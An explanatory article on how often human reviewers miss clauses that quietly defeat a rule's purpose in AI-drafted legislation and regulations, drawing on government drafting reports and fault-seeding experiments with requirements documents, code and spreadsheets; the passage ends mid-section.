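# How reliably human reviewers catch self-defeating provisions in AI-drafted documents

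## Self-defeating provisions and the people who check AI drafts

A self-defeating provision is a clause, definition, exception or omission that looks reasonable but prevents a document from achieving its stated purpose. Such provisions appear in statutes, regulations, contracts and technical specifications, and some are in laws already in force. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence, but it has become more pressing because large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now draft bills and regulations. An AI draft is a document that a language model wrote wholly or mostly and that people then check. Those people are responsible for finding any self-defeating provisions.

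Almost no one has directly counted how often people who check AI drafts miss self-defeating provisions, so the rate is hard to estimate. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately put errors into documents, code or spreadsheets and count how many reviewers find them.

### A deadline that never starts

Take an invented safety rule for pipelines. Its stated purpose is to let the regulator and the emergency services learn of leaks early. Two of its provisions, several pages apart, are these:

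- An operator must report a leak within 24 hours of confirming it.
- A leak is confirmed when the operator's investigation of it closes.

The 24-hour reporting period starts when the investigation closes, but no provision sets a deadline for closing it. The operator therefore chooses when the period starts, and owes no report while its file stays open. A careful engineering team acting in good faith might spend four months working out why a weld failed, close the file, report the next morning and still comply.

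Each provision seems sound when read alone. The reporting duty specifies who must act and by when, and 24 hours is a demanding limit. The definition addresses a question that a good drafter would ask, since no regulator wants an alarm for every faulty sensor, and it ties confirmation to an event that leaves a record. Engineers would probably object to a fixed closing date, because the cause of a leak can take months to find. The fault appears only when a reader applies the definition to the reporting duty and finds that there is no latest day on which a report could fall due.

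This makes the clause harder to catch than the best-known mistakes in AI text, such as invented court cases, which a reviewer can detect by looking them up. The pipeline rule contains no false statement, so checking each sentence against outside sources won't reveal the problem.

The real American rule requires operators of gas pipelines to give notice at the earliest practicable moment after discovery and "no later than one hour after confirmed discovery", in the text that FindLaw reproduces. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines confirmed discovery as the moment when an operator can reasonably determine that a reportable event has occurred, "even if only based on a preliminary evaluation". This wording means an operator cannot wait for its final report. The same one-hour limit applies to hazardous liquid pipelines. It dates from *Pipeline Safety* (2017),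 a rule by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), in which the agency said it expected quicker reporting to benefit the public and the environment.

If a drafter replaced the phrase about preliminary evaluation with "on completion of the operator's investigation", the one-hour limit would stop working. The duty to give notice at the earliest practicable moment would still apply, because it starts at discovery and does not depend on the definition. The invented rule has no second trigger, so one bad definition would disable it.

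### Five ways to defeat the same rule

The pipeline rule could fail through other clauses too. The table gives one version of each main form.

| Form | Version in the pipeline rule | Why the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| An exception wider than the rule | Operators need not report leaks that they are managing under their own maintenance plans. | Every operator has a plan and can put any leak into it. |
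| A definition that empties a duty | A leak is confirmed when the operator's investigation closes. | The operator decides when the duty begins, if ever. |
| A missing trigger or enforcement step | Operators must report leaks, but no clause names a recipient or a penalty. | No office is watching for late reports, and silence costs nothing. |
| A measure that does not track the goal | The regulator grades operators on the share of confirmed leaks that they report within 24 hours. | An operator that confirms slowly can still earn a perfect grade. |
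| A precedence clause that overrides the protection | Where this rule and the operator's safety manual differ, the manual governs. | A manual with a 30-day reporting period replaces the 24-hour deadline. |

The forms overlap. The running example has both an emptying definition and a missing trigger, and either rewriting the definition or adding a closing date would fix it.

These provisions also make different demands on a reviewer. A reviewer can catch an overly broad exception by asking which cases remain outside it. The precedence clause is harder to catch because the damage lies in a second document, which the reviewer may not have. To find the flaw in the grading measure, a reviewer has to think about how operators will behave once their grades depend on it, and close reading of the text helps little with that.

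A provision is self-defeating only if it defeats at least part of the document's own stated purpose, so plenty of bad drafting doesn't qualify. A vague term may cause litigation without defeating anything, and a policy that the reviewer dislikes is not a fault. A legislature that knowingly exempts small pipelines has made a narrower rule, which may still do what the legislature wanted. If the same exemption is added by mistake to a rule whose stated purpose is to cover every pipeline, it partly defeats that purpose. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the document is for, which the text under review may not reliably show.

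### Accident, intent and missing text

A drafter could produce the pipeline clause by mistake, after borrowing the definition of "confirmed" from an accident-investigation manual, or a lobbyist for the operators could write it on purpose. The reviewer sees the same text either way, so a method that catches the accidental clause should also catch the deliberate one if both appear in the same place.

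Deliberate faults may well appear in different places from accidental ones. Accidental faults gather where the drafting is difficult, and experienced reviewers slow down there. Someone who wants a rule to fail can put the fault in a dull definitions section or an annex that arrives late. That person is also ready to use the gap from the first day, while an accidental gap may lie unused for years.

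The concern about deliberate clauses is mostly about what could happen. *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, by McQue, includes an interview with Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives. Priestley said policy staff worry that lobbyists could draft amendments with AI and get them into a bill without a thorough legal review, but knew of no specific case. Priestley also said an AI company could tilt its models' drafting towards its own policy interests. Outsiders would have trouble tracing either practice. The public usually does not know whether outside interests supplied the language of a regulation, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

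Some faults are of commission, where words on the page do the harm, as the definition of "confirmed" does. Others are of omission, where the harm comes from missing words, such as a closing date for investigations. A reader can query an odd definition, but to notice a missing clause they must already have some idea of what a complete rule contains. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay by a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, says that language models are prone to omissions as well as misstatements.

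### Counting what reviewers find

Researchers need documents with known faults to measure how well people review. These can be planted faults, also called seeded defects, which a researcher adds on purpose, or natural faults, which the authors made unintentionally.

The detection rate is the share of known faults that a reviewer or team reports, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist. Suppose a researcher plants 20 faults in a draft regulation and a reviewer submits 15 comments. Nine comments each identify a different planted fault, and the other six are false alarms that flag sound text. The detection rate is 9/20, or 45 percent, and the miss rate is 55 percent.

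A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who objected to every definition in the pipeline rule would flag the self-defeating one, but the drafters might stop reading the list of objections before they reached it.

When researchers plant faults in a document, they know exactly how many there are to find, but the faults they choose may be easier or harder to see than the ones real authors make. Natural faults avoid this problem, but nobody knows how many a document contains. A study of natural faults can count only those that somebody eventually found, so it tends to overstate how well the reviewers did.

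Detections are also hard to score, especially for self-defeating provisions. Suppose a reviewer of the pipeline rule writes in the margin, "Definition of 'confirmed' could be clearer." A lenient scorer would count this as a detection because the reviewer flagged the right line, but a strict scorer would not, because the comment doesn't show that the reviewer noticed the deadline never starts. The strict count is more useful for this kind of clause, since drafters who received such a comment might polish the sentence and leave the defect in place.

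### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, and gas pipelines. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The aim was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can take months or years for complex rules.

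At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Staff would do the rest, including catching the model's errors. One employee took this to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Proofreading is unlikely to catch the flaw in the pipeline clause, which contains nothing that a proofreader would mark. The department also had fewer people to check drafts, having had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

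The report describes one actual fault. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Someone presumably noticed this because the omission was so large. A single draft made from a few keywords is weak evidence about what the department would produce for actual use.

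The report has no figures on how often reviewers miss faults. ProPublica learned that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was still unpublished, so outsiders could not examine it. A proposed rule also goes through White House review and public comment before it takes effect, so agency staff are not its only readers. Later research may not fill the gap easily. In a September 2026 abstract, Dooling treats AI drafting of federal regulations as an established practice, and adds that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI text can pass undetected. Without a list of AI-drafted rules, nobody outside government can work out what share of them contain faults that reviewers missed.

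Ascher proposes limiting such plans, arguing that agencies should not use a model's output where verifying it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits the holding of one case, but would struggle to check that it fits all relevant precedent. The same is true of self-defeating provisions. Someone who already suspects the definition of "confirmed" can test it in a minute, but certifying that no definition in a long rule disables any duty means tracing every duty through every definition, which is nearly as much work as drafting the rule again. Ascher also warns that confident, polished prose may lead reviewers to defer to the model, an effect that experimenters have since tried to measure. Review under pressure, Ascher adds, can turn into rubber-stamping.

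### The strain on the House's drafting office

Reviewers at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel may already be past Ascher's limit. The attorneys in this nonpartisan office turn the policy ideas of members of Congress into statutory text. Politico, which interviewed eight current and former officials, reported in August 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups have begun sending the office bills written with ChatGPT or Claude. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, a person who has advised the office said that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would take to write it from scratch.

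Politico's sources described three kinds of error. Models confuse similar legal instruments, such as a tax credit and a tax deduction, cite the wrong statutes, and write definitions that are too narrow. For example, a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a federal programme. That definition is at least partly self-defeating if the programme was meant to reach the whole country. Like the pipeline clause, it looks complete where it appears but causes problems in another section.

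These examples show that experienced drafters do catch definitions of this type in AI drafts, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar definitions the same attorneys missed. Politico found no bill voted on in either chamber that turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is only mildly reassuring, because the finding leaves out partly AI-written bills, and one congressional staffer said that people who draft with AI tend not to talk about it.

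Some of the burden may have little to do with AI. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March 2026 that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", but he also said that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a human or a computer produced it. Requests rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period of the previous one, but only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns in their twenties write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Nobody can say whether AI drafts are worse without a miss rate for human drafts.

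The conditions of review are better documented. According to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025. It had 68 attorneys in the second year, which works out to about 760 documents per attorney over the two years, or roughly three every two working days, though an amendment can be very short. The attorneys' average experience had fallen from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. To save time, the office had also set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text. Bills on that track get no legal review, so no one in the office would check them for self-defeating provisions. Burke gave no figure for how many bills take that route.

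Software helps with only part of this. The office's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. It can expose an amendment aimed at the wrong paragraph, but it would not flag the pipeline definition, because that definition would be placed where its drafter specified.

Ward Hussey, the principal drafter of House tax bills for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the consequences before writing any statutory language, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). A drafter who asked the people who wrote the pipeline rule when the 24 hours should start, and who decides, would probably have found the problem before there was a clause to review. This practice was in decline long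 before language models arrived, as the blog acknowledges, but a bill that comes straight from a chatbot skips the conversation altogether. The staff who send it may also be less able to explain a definition's purpose to an attorney who is checking it. Politico's sources said that people who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

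Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that researchers could get the missing numbers by giving trained people and language models the same draft legislation, asking both to spot errors and inconsistencies, and comparing the results. If the researchers planted the errors beforehand, they could calculate a detection rate for each group.

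## Experiments with faults planted in requirements documents

Software researchers have run experiments of this kind on requirements documents since the early 1990s. An analyst or customer writes a requirements document before coding begins, to tell programmers what the finished system must do. Like a regulation or a contract, it sets out duties, conditions, definitions and exceptions in ordinary language. One difference is that a programmer who finds a nonsensical requirement will usually ask about it, while a pipeline operator who finds a gap in a reporting rule may keep quiet.

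The standard check on a requirements document is the inspection, which Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes the usual steps. Each member of a small team reads the document alone and notes possible faults, the team meets to discuss them, and the author corrects the document.

### Nine teams and a railway

In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed having N teams inspect the same document separately, after which a moderator combines their findings and removes duplicates. Using several teams helps only if they notice different faults.

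In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) planted 99 faults, in six categories, in a 22-page specification for a railway traffic control system. Nine teams of three students looked for the faults using ad hoc reading, which has no prescribed method. On average, a team found 35.1 percent of the faults. Together, the teams found 77 faults (77.8 percent) and missed 22, and no fault was found by every team. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi (1997) later reported these results alongside their own in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*.

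Kantorowitz and colleagues attribute the 99 planted faults to the 1990 study, apparently by mistake. In their abstract, Martin and Tsai describe a pilot study and mention no planted faults. Schneider and colleagues describe a known number of injected faults and nine teams, and Porter and colleagues credit the 1992 experiment with the 99 faults, the 27 students and both percentages. The table of experiments in the 1997 paper lists ten teams for the 1990 study. The mix-up makes one set of numbers look like two. Schneider and colleagues say their results confirm the earlier ones, but the detection rates come from a single class of students.

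If each team had had a 35.1 percent chance of catching each fault, independently of the other teams, the nine teams would together have missed about two faults, but they missed 22. Some faults were hard for every team to find, so the teams tended to miss the same ones. Extra reviewers therefore catch fewer additional faults than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

The extra teams also took many hours of work. Porter and colleagues report a total of 324 person-hours over a week and a half, or 12 hours per student, although Kantorowitz and colleagues give each team only six hours. By the larger figure, a single team spent about one person-hour for each fault it found, and the other eight spent nearly seven person-hours for each fault they added. An office that copied the design would need 27 reviewers for one document, equal to about two-fifths of the attorneys in the House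 drafting office.

### A costume shop and a missile launcher

Kantorowitz and colleagues ran six more experiments at the Technion in Haifa to find out whether the result depended on the railway document. One document, two pages long, describes a system for a shop that rents and sells costumes. A systems analyst and an expert in costume marketing wrote it, and the researchers then added 18 faults. The other, three pages long, describes an automatic missile launcher for vehicles in hostile territory. It is clearly a classroom exercise, since the customer is "Colombian Mafia Ltd." and the last clause calls for one programmer to be decapitated for each day of delay. The paper reports 17 planted faults in this document, and the published rates fit that total, but the appendix lists 21.

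Most of the readers were fourth-year students, but those in the last two experiments were first-year students who had taken only two basic programming courses. All worked in teams of three.

| Document | Readers | Planted faults | One team, on average | All teams together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, 22 pages | Advanced students | 99 | 35.1% | 77.8% (nine teams) |
| Costume shop, 2 pages | Fourth-year students | 18 | 38.9% | 83.3% (seven teams) |
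| Missile launcher, 3 pages | Fourth-year students | 17 | 36% | 76.4% (eight teams) |
| Costume shop, 2 pages | First-year students | 18 | 22.9% | 62.1% (eight teams) |
| Missile launcher, 3 pages | First-year students | 17 | 20.1% | 58.8% (seven teams) |

The three documents differ greatly in size and subject, yet a team of advanced students found between 35 and 39 percent of the faults in each. The readers' training made much more difference than the document did. A first-year team found little more than half as many faults as a fourth-year team, and adding more first-year teams only partly made up the difference. The combined findings of 21 first-year students still missed about two in five of the faults in the missile document.

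Kantorowitz and colleagues gave seven teams 20 minutes with the costume-shop document and another seven teams 40 minutes, and the detection rates were roughly the same. They concluded that 20 minutes was enough for these students to find all the faults they could. With only seven teams in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain, and even the shorter limit allowed ten minutes a page, which is generous for someone reviewing a long bill. Still, the result suggests that the students missed most of the faults because they read the faulty lines and saw nothing wrong, not because they ran out of time. Catching those faults would probably have required a different way of reading or a different reviewer.

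### Contradictions and gaps

The 18 costume-shop faults consist of seven contradictions, four missing functions and seven missing pieces of information. For the 20-minute experiment, Kantorowitz and colleagues counted how many of the seven teams found each fault.

Six teams found each of the two easiest faults to find, both of which are contradictions. In one, the system must list customers active over the last three years, but a later line has it delete customer records after two years. In the other, the system supports cancelling orders, but guaranteed orders cannot be cancelled. A lawyer would probably read the second as a rule with an exception rather than a fault.

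The three faults that no team found are all omissions. The document does not provide for online help or define the contents of an invoice, and its stock database does not separate seasonal items from the rest. The invoice result is surprising because five teams noticed that the document does not define the contents of an order. Perhaps reviewers who had reported one missing definition saw no need to report the other, or perhaps the scorer did not let a general remark count for both.

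Three faults are too few to be strong evidence. Eleven of the 18 planted faults were omissions, so three picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five. The five faults that most teams found are somewhat stronger evidence. Four of them were contradictions, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

A later experiment with security requirements had a similar result. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), readers who used an existing method called PBR Black Hat found 54.8 percent of the planted inconsistencies, but only 32.2 percent of the omissions, 31 percent of the incorrect facts and 29.5 percent of the ambiguities. This could be because both parts of an inconsistency are on the page for the reader to compare, while finding an omission requires the reader to work out what is missing.

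The costume-shop document also has a line much like a self-defeating provision. Line 10 says the system will keep only a customer's name and address, and will delete them after two years. A privacy-minded drafter might well write that sentence, and it reads well on its own, but it defeats three other lines. Those lines call for lists of customers active over three years, of customers by the age of their children, and of troublemakers. Six teams caught the first conflict, five caught the second, and at most four caught the third, so some teams saw a problem with line 10 but missed at least one of the lines it defeated.

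The planted faults match some of the forms of self-defeating provision better than others.

| Form of self-defeating provision | Nearest planted fault in the costume shop | Teams that found it, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| An exception wider than the rule | Customers may cancel orders, but not guaranteed ones. | 6 |
| A definition that empties a duty | A customer record is only a name and address, so nobody can list customers by their children's ages. | 5 |
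| A missing trigger or enforcement step | Issuing an invoice does not update the stock. | 4 or fewer |
| A precedence clause that overrides the protection | Every costume in stock is for sale, including reserved ones. | 4 or fewer |
| A measure that does not track the goal | None | – |

The planted faults only loosely match self-defeating provisions. The exception for guaranteed orders is narrow, while the dangerous kind of exception cancels the whole rule. The costume-shop clause about sales is six lines below the clause it overrides, whereas the safety manual in the pipeline example is a separate document. No planted fault resembles the grading measure, so these experiments don't show how often readers would catch a provision like it.

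The definition of "confirmed" in the pipeline rule also differs from the contradictions that students found easily. The shop cannot keep a record for three years and delete it after two, but the pipeline operator can obey both the 24-hour duty and the definition. A reader who searches for statements that cannot both be true would miss the problem. The high rates for contradictions therefore probably overstate how well reviewers of legal text would do, and the rates for missing functions may be a better guide.

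The missile-launcher document has a closer match. One requirement raises an aircraft's hazard level to the maximum if, among other things, it is flying below two kilometres. The radar reports altitude only as low, medium or high, so the software cannot determine whether the condition is met. Like the 24-hour deadline, the requirement looks strict, but its trigger does not work. Kantorowitz and colleagues print fault-by-fault counts only for the costume shop, so they give no separate detection rate for this fault.

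### Newer trials, with and without ChatGPT

The N-fold experiments have no false-alarm rate. Kantorowitz and colleagues analysed only the faults they had planted, so neither false alarms nor genuine faults outside the planted set affected a team's results.

In *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026) scored their readers more strictly. They gave 38 master's students in Madrid a 15-question checklist and short requirements documents for two video games, Arkanoid and Snake. The students had to say which requirement broke which item on the checklist, and why. If a student found the right location but gave an irrelevant reason, the answer counted as a false alarm. A test of whether reviewers catch self-defeating provisions would need equally strict scoring.

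The students' average F1 score was 0.464. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were genuine. If the two shares were about equal, the students found a little under half of the faults, and a little over half of their reports were wrong. Adding diagrams to the text made almost no difference on average.

While marking the answers, the researchers found that students had reported valid violations that the experts who planted the faults had not recorded. The researchers added these to the answer key, bringing it to 96 issues for the 10 Arkanoid requirements and 87 for the nine Snake requirements. If experts can overlook faults in a document they spoiled themselves, a count of planted faults does not include everything wrong with a text.

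In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) then tested whether an AI assistant helps. In May 2025, 34 undergraduates in Florence inspected longer versions of the same two games, with about 40 requirements and 20 flaws in each. Half of the students used ChatGPT only on the first document and half only on the second. Their F1 scores for finding flaws were about 8 percent lower with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Students who began without it improved by about 12 percent between the two sessions, compared with about 7 percent for those who began with it.

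This is some evidence against relying on a chatbot to make up for a reviewer's inexperience, but it is dated because the students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. The flaws also differed from self-defeating provisions. Most of the nine types concerned wording, such as vague pronouns or weak verbs, only two required comparing one requirement with another, and none was a missing clause. People had written the requirements, so the experiment tested AI as a reviewer's assistant, not as a drafter.

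In the same experiment, students who took longer scored lower. The slower students may have been struggling, so this does not show that reading faster helps, but it is consistent with the costume-shop result that extra time alone helps little.

### Warned readers and crowded pages

All of these readers knew that the documents contained faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues gave their students a lecture on inspection and the types of fault planted in the documents. In one run, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and missing functions too. The students found only a few faults of those kinds, and the researchers discarded the run.

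That discarded run is probably closer to ordinary review than the ones they kept. An agency lawyer told to check a Gemini draft may get no list of fault types and is unlikely to hear that something is missing. Kantorowitz and colleagues give no numbers for the run, but it suggests that even the modest detection rates for omissions depend on readers being told to look for them.

Using students probably biases the rates in the other direction. Kantorowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which software professionals found more faults than students did in the same requirements, but the differences between reading methods were nearly the same for both groups. Student experiments may therefore be a fair guide to which faults are harder to catch and which methods work better, but a poor guide to how many faults an experienced drafter would miss. A legislative attorney also knows the subject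 and has a career at stake, whereas the students in Haifa had half an hour to review requirements for a costume shop.

The number of faults per page is harder to allow for. The railway document averaged four or five planted faults per page, the missile launcher document nearly six and the costume shop document nine. A student who finds something every few minutes has a good reason to keep reading closely. A reviewer of a long AI-drafted regulation might read forty pages without a fault before reaching its only self-defeating definition. The N-fold researchers did not test the same document with fewer faults, so their results cannot be used to correct for this difference.

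## Experiments with faults in code and spreadsheets

Code gives a firmer test of reviewers than requirements documents do, because researchers can run a program to see whether a supposed fault makes it fail. Experiments on code began in the 1970s, and researchers later used the same approach with spreadsheets, which are in effect small programs. Some newer studies use security flaws, which are the closest match in code to a clause that reads well but defeats its purpose, because the program works normally until someone exploits the flaw.

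### Inspection at IBM

An IBM inspection, as Fagan describes it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), is much more formal than a careful read-through. Four people take part: the designer, the coder who turns the design into a program, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After an overview of the design, they study the documents alone and then meet for no more than two hours at a time, because most teams find fewer errors after that. At the meeting one person, usually the coder, explains in their own words how the program will work, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions until they recognise an error. The moderator writes it down and the team moves on without looking for a solution. The designer or coder fixes the errors later, and the moderator checks the fixes.

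Fagan counts as an error anything that "precludes the attainment of expected or previously specified results", which fits self-defeating provisions well. The spoken explanation would suit them too. Suppose a pipeline company's compliance officer had to describe, step by step, what the company would do after a leak. The officer would reach "we close the investigation, and then we have 24 hours", and someone might ask when the investigation has to close.

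Fagan reports that two inspections, one of the design and one of the code, together found 82 percent of the errors in a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna. They found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found eight more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. These were natural faults, so some may have gone undetected and the true rate may be lower. In a systems programming project, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors detected during development.

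### One reader or a whole team

Later reviews of the research give lower rates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that a single inspector finds 20 to 40 percent of the faults in code. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which whole inspections found an average of 57 percent of the faults.

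The two figures differ mainly because one is for a single reader and the other is for a team. If each reader finds 30 percent of the faults and their misses are independent, two readers will together find 51 percent and three will find 66 percent. An average of 57 percent is therefore about what a small team should find. The team figure also covers both code and design documents, and it may be too high if, like Fagan's, it relies partly on natural faults.

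Estimates for single inspectors vary. Panko had earlier put the figure at about half in *Hitting the Wall* (1996) and at 40 to 60 percent in *Thinking is Bad* (2008). The sources listed for the 2016 range include an experiment by Basili and Selby, whose own report gives an average of 50 percent. A cautious estimate is that one person reading code misses between 40 and 80 percent of the faults.

Adding inspectors brings diminishing returns. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a controlled experiment that compared inspections by one, two and four people. Two inspectors found significantly more faults than one, but four did little better than two.

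### What programmers found, and what they saw but did not report

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in one small program, using seven methods. Inspecting the code in groups worked as well as running the program. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the effort involved. Individuals differed enormously in how many errors they found.

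Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment, which they published in a journal in 1987. They recruited 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs, between 145 and 365 lines long, contained 34 faults, some natural and some planted. Each person checked three programs, using a different technique on each:

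- Code readers worked out what each small part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
- Functional testers used the specification to choose test inputs, then ran the program without seeing its code.
- Structural testers chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once, and saw the specification only afterwards.

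People found 50 percent of the faults on average, with individual results ranging from none to all. Among the professionals, code readers did best, at roughly 60 percent, although most of the professionals were used to functional testing and believed it was the most effective technique. The most senior group found more faults than the others, but years of professional experience correlated only weakly with the number found.

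Code reading was especially good at exposing interface faults, in which one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it. The pipeline rule has this kind of fault because its reporting duty depends on a definition several pages away. A reviewer could apply code reading to a regulation by writing down what each provision requires, combining the results, and comparing them with the stated purpose, though this would be slow for a long rule.

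The structural testers had more trouble with omissions, and 44 percent of them found none in the program they tested. They had chosen their tests by looking at the code, which doesn't show what its author left out. Reviewers who get a draft regulation without a clear account of its purpose have a similar problem.

The testers missed some faults even when the program printed incorrect output. Their own runs exposed about two-thirds of the faults in this way, but they reported only 70 percent of those.

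### Spreadsheets with planted errors

Spreadsheet reviewers do slightly better than code reviewers. Panko's 2016 review covers nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60 percent of the errors on average.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 60 undergraduates studying information systems. Working alone, they found 63 percent of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups reported 83 percent. The improvement came entirely from pooling what members had found alone, since no group found a new error. One group left out an error that a member had found.

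If three readers each find 63 percent of the errors independently, together they should find 95 percent. The groups missed 17 percent instead of 5, so their members tended to miss the same errors, as the teams did in the N-fold experiments.

Detection rates also vary widely around the 60 percent average, depending on the error. Panko's review describes a 2004 study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10 percent of the participants caught each of the three hardest, and half of the 14 errors had detection rates below 40 percent. More than 40 percent of the participants missed even the simplest errors. If self-defeating provisions are as hard to catch as Anderson's three hardest errors, reviewers will catch far fewer of them than the 60 percent average suggests.

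Panko's 2008 paper roughly estimates that reviewers catch 85 to 99 percent of slips, such as typing a wrong number, 40 to 60 percent of faulty formulas, and close to none of the errors in the overall model, including omissions. A self-defeating provision most resembles a modelling error, because each sentence may be correct while the whole fails to achieve its purpose. But the near-zero estimate is probably too pessimistic for a reader who has been warned. The students who reviewed the costume-shop document found some of its missing functions, and readers in the Basili and Selby experiment found omissions in code.

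People seem to be particularly bad at checking their own work. In Panko's 1996 experiment, 72 students built a spreadsheet to price a wall, and 27 of them got it wrong. Of the 30 errors, 17 were omissions, and 11 of those came from overlooking that each crew had two people. After a 20-minute lesson, 19 of the students with faulty spreadsheets tried to debug them without knowing whether they contained an error, and only three succeeded. Reviewers of an AI draft did not write the text and may notice more of its faults, but those who wrote the prompt could overlook the same thing in both the request and the review.

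### Reviewers' confidence in their own work

After each session, the professionals in the Basili and Selby experiment estimated what share of the faults they had found. On average they estimated 75 percent but had found only 50 percent. Code readers judged their own results most accurately, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. Panko's students were also overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet individually.

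Panko suggests that reviewers feel thorough because they remember the errors they caught and are unaware of the ones they missed. A lawyer who has corrected 12 clauses in an AI draft may feel equally thorough whether the draft began with 13 faults or 30.

Two reviewers can better estimate how many faults they missed by comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals they catch a second time. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40 percent. If the second reviewer caught 40 percent of all the faults, the total is 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20. The two have found 14 different faults between them, so about six remain unfound.

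This calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimated total too low, and a clause that almost everybody misses hardly affects the estimate. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated thousands of two-person code inspections and found that a refined version of the calculation still led to better decisions than a policy of never reinspecting. Few organisations seem to reinspect at all. In a Hewlett-Packard survey that they cite, more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything.

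### Programs that work but are not secure

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cause harm. Ordinary users may never notice it, because the program does what they ask. To find it, a reviewer has to imagine someone with different aims from theirs, much as a reviewer of the pipeline rule has to imagine an operator who doesn't want to report promptly.

Reviewers have difficulty finding faults even when that is their only task. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley doctoral dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven. Reviewers' effectiveness was generally low, varied widely, and was not linked to experience or education.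 Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

These reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws. Most people who review code focus on other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed roughly 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they look for when reviewing code, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

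### Not knowing and not looking

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they don't know what it looks like or because they aren't looking for it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment that helps separate these two causes. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The invitation did not mention security.

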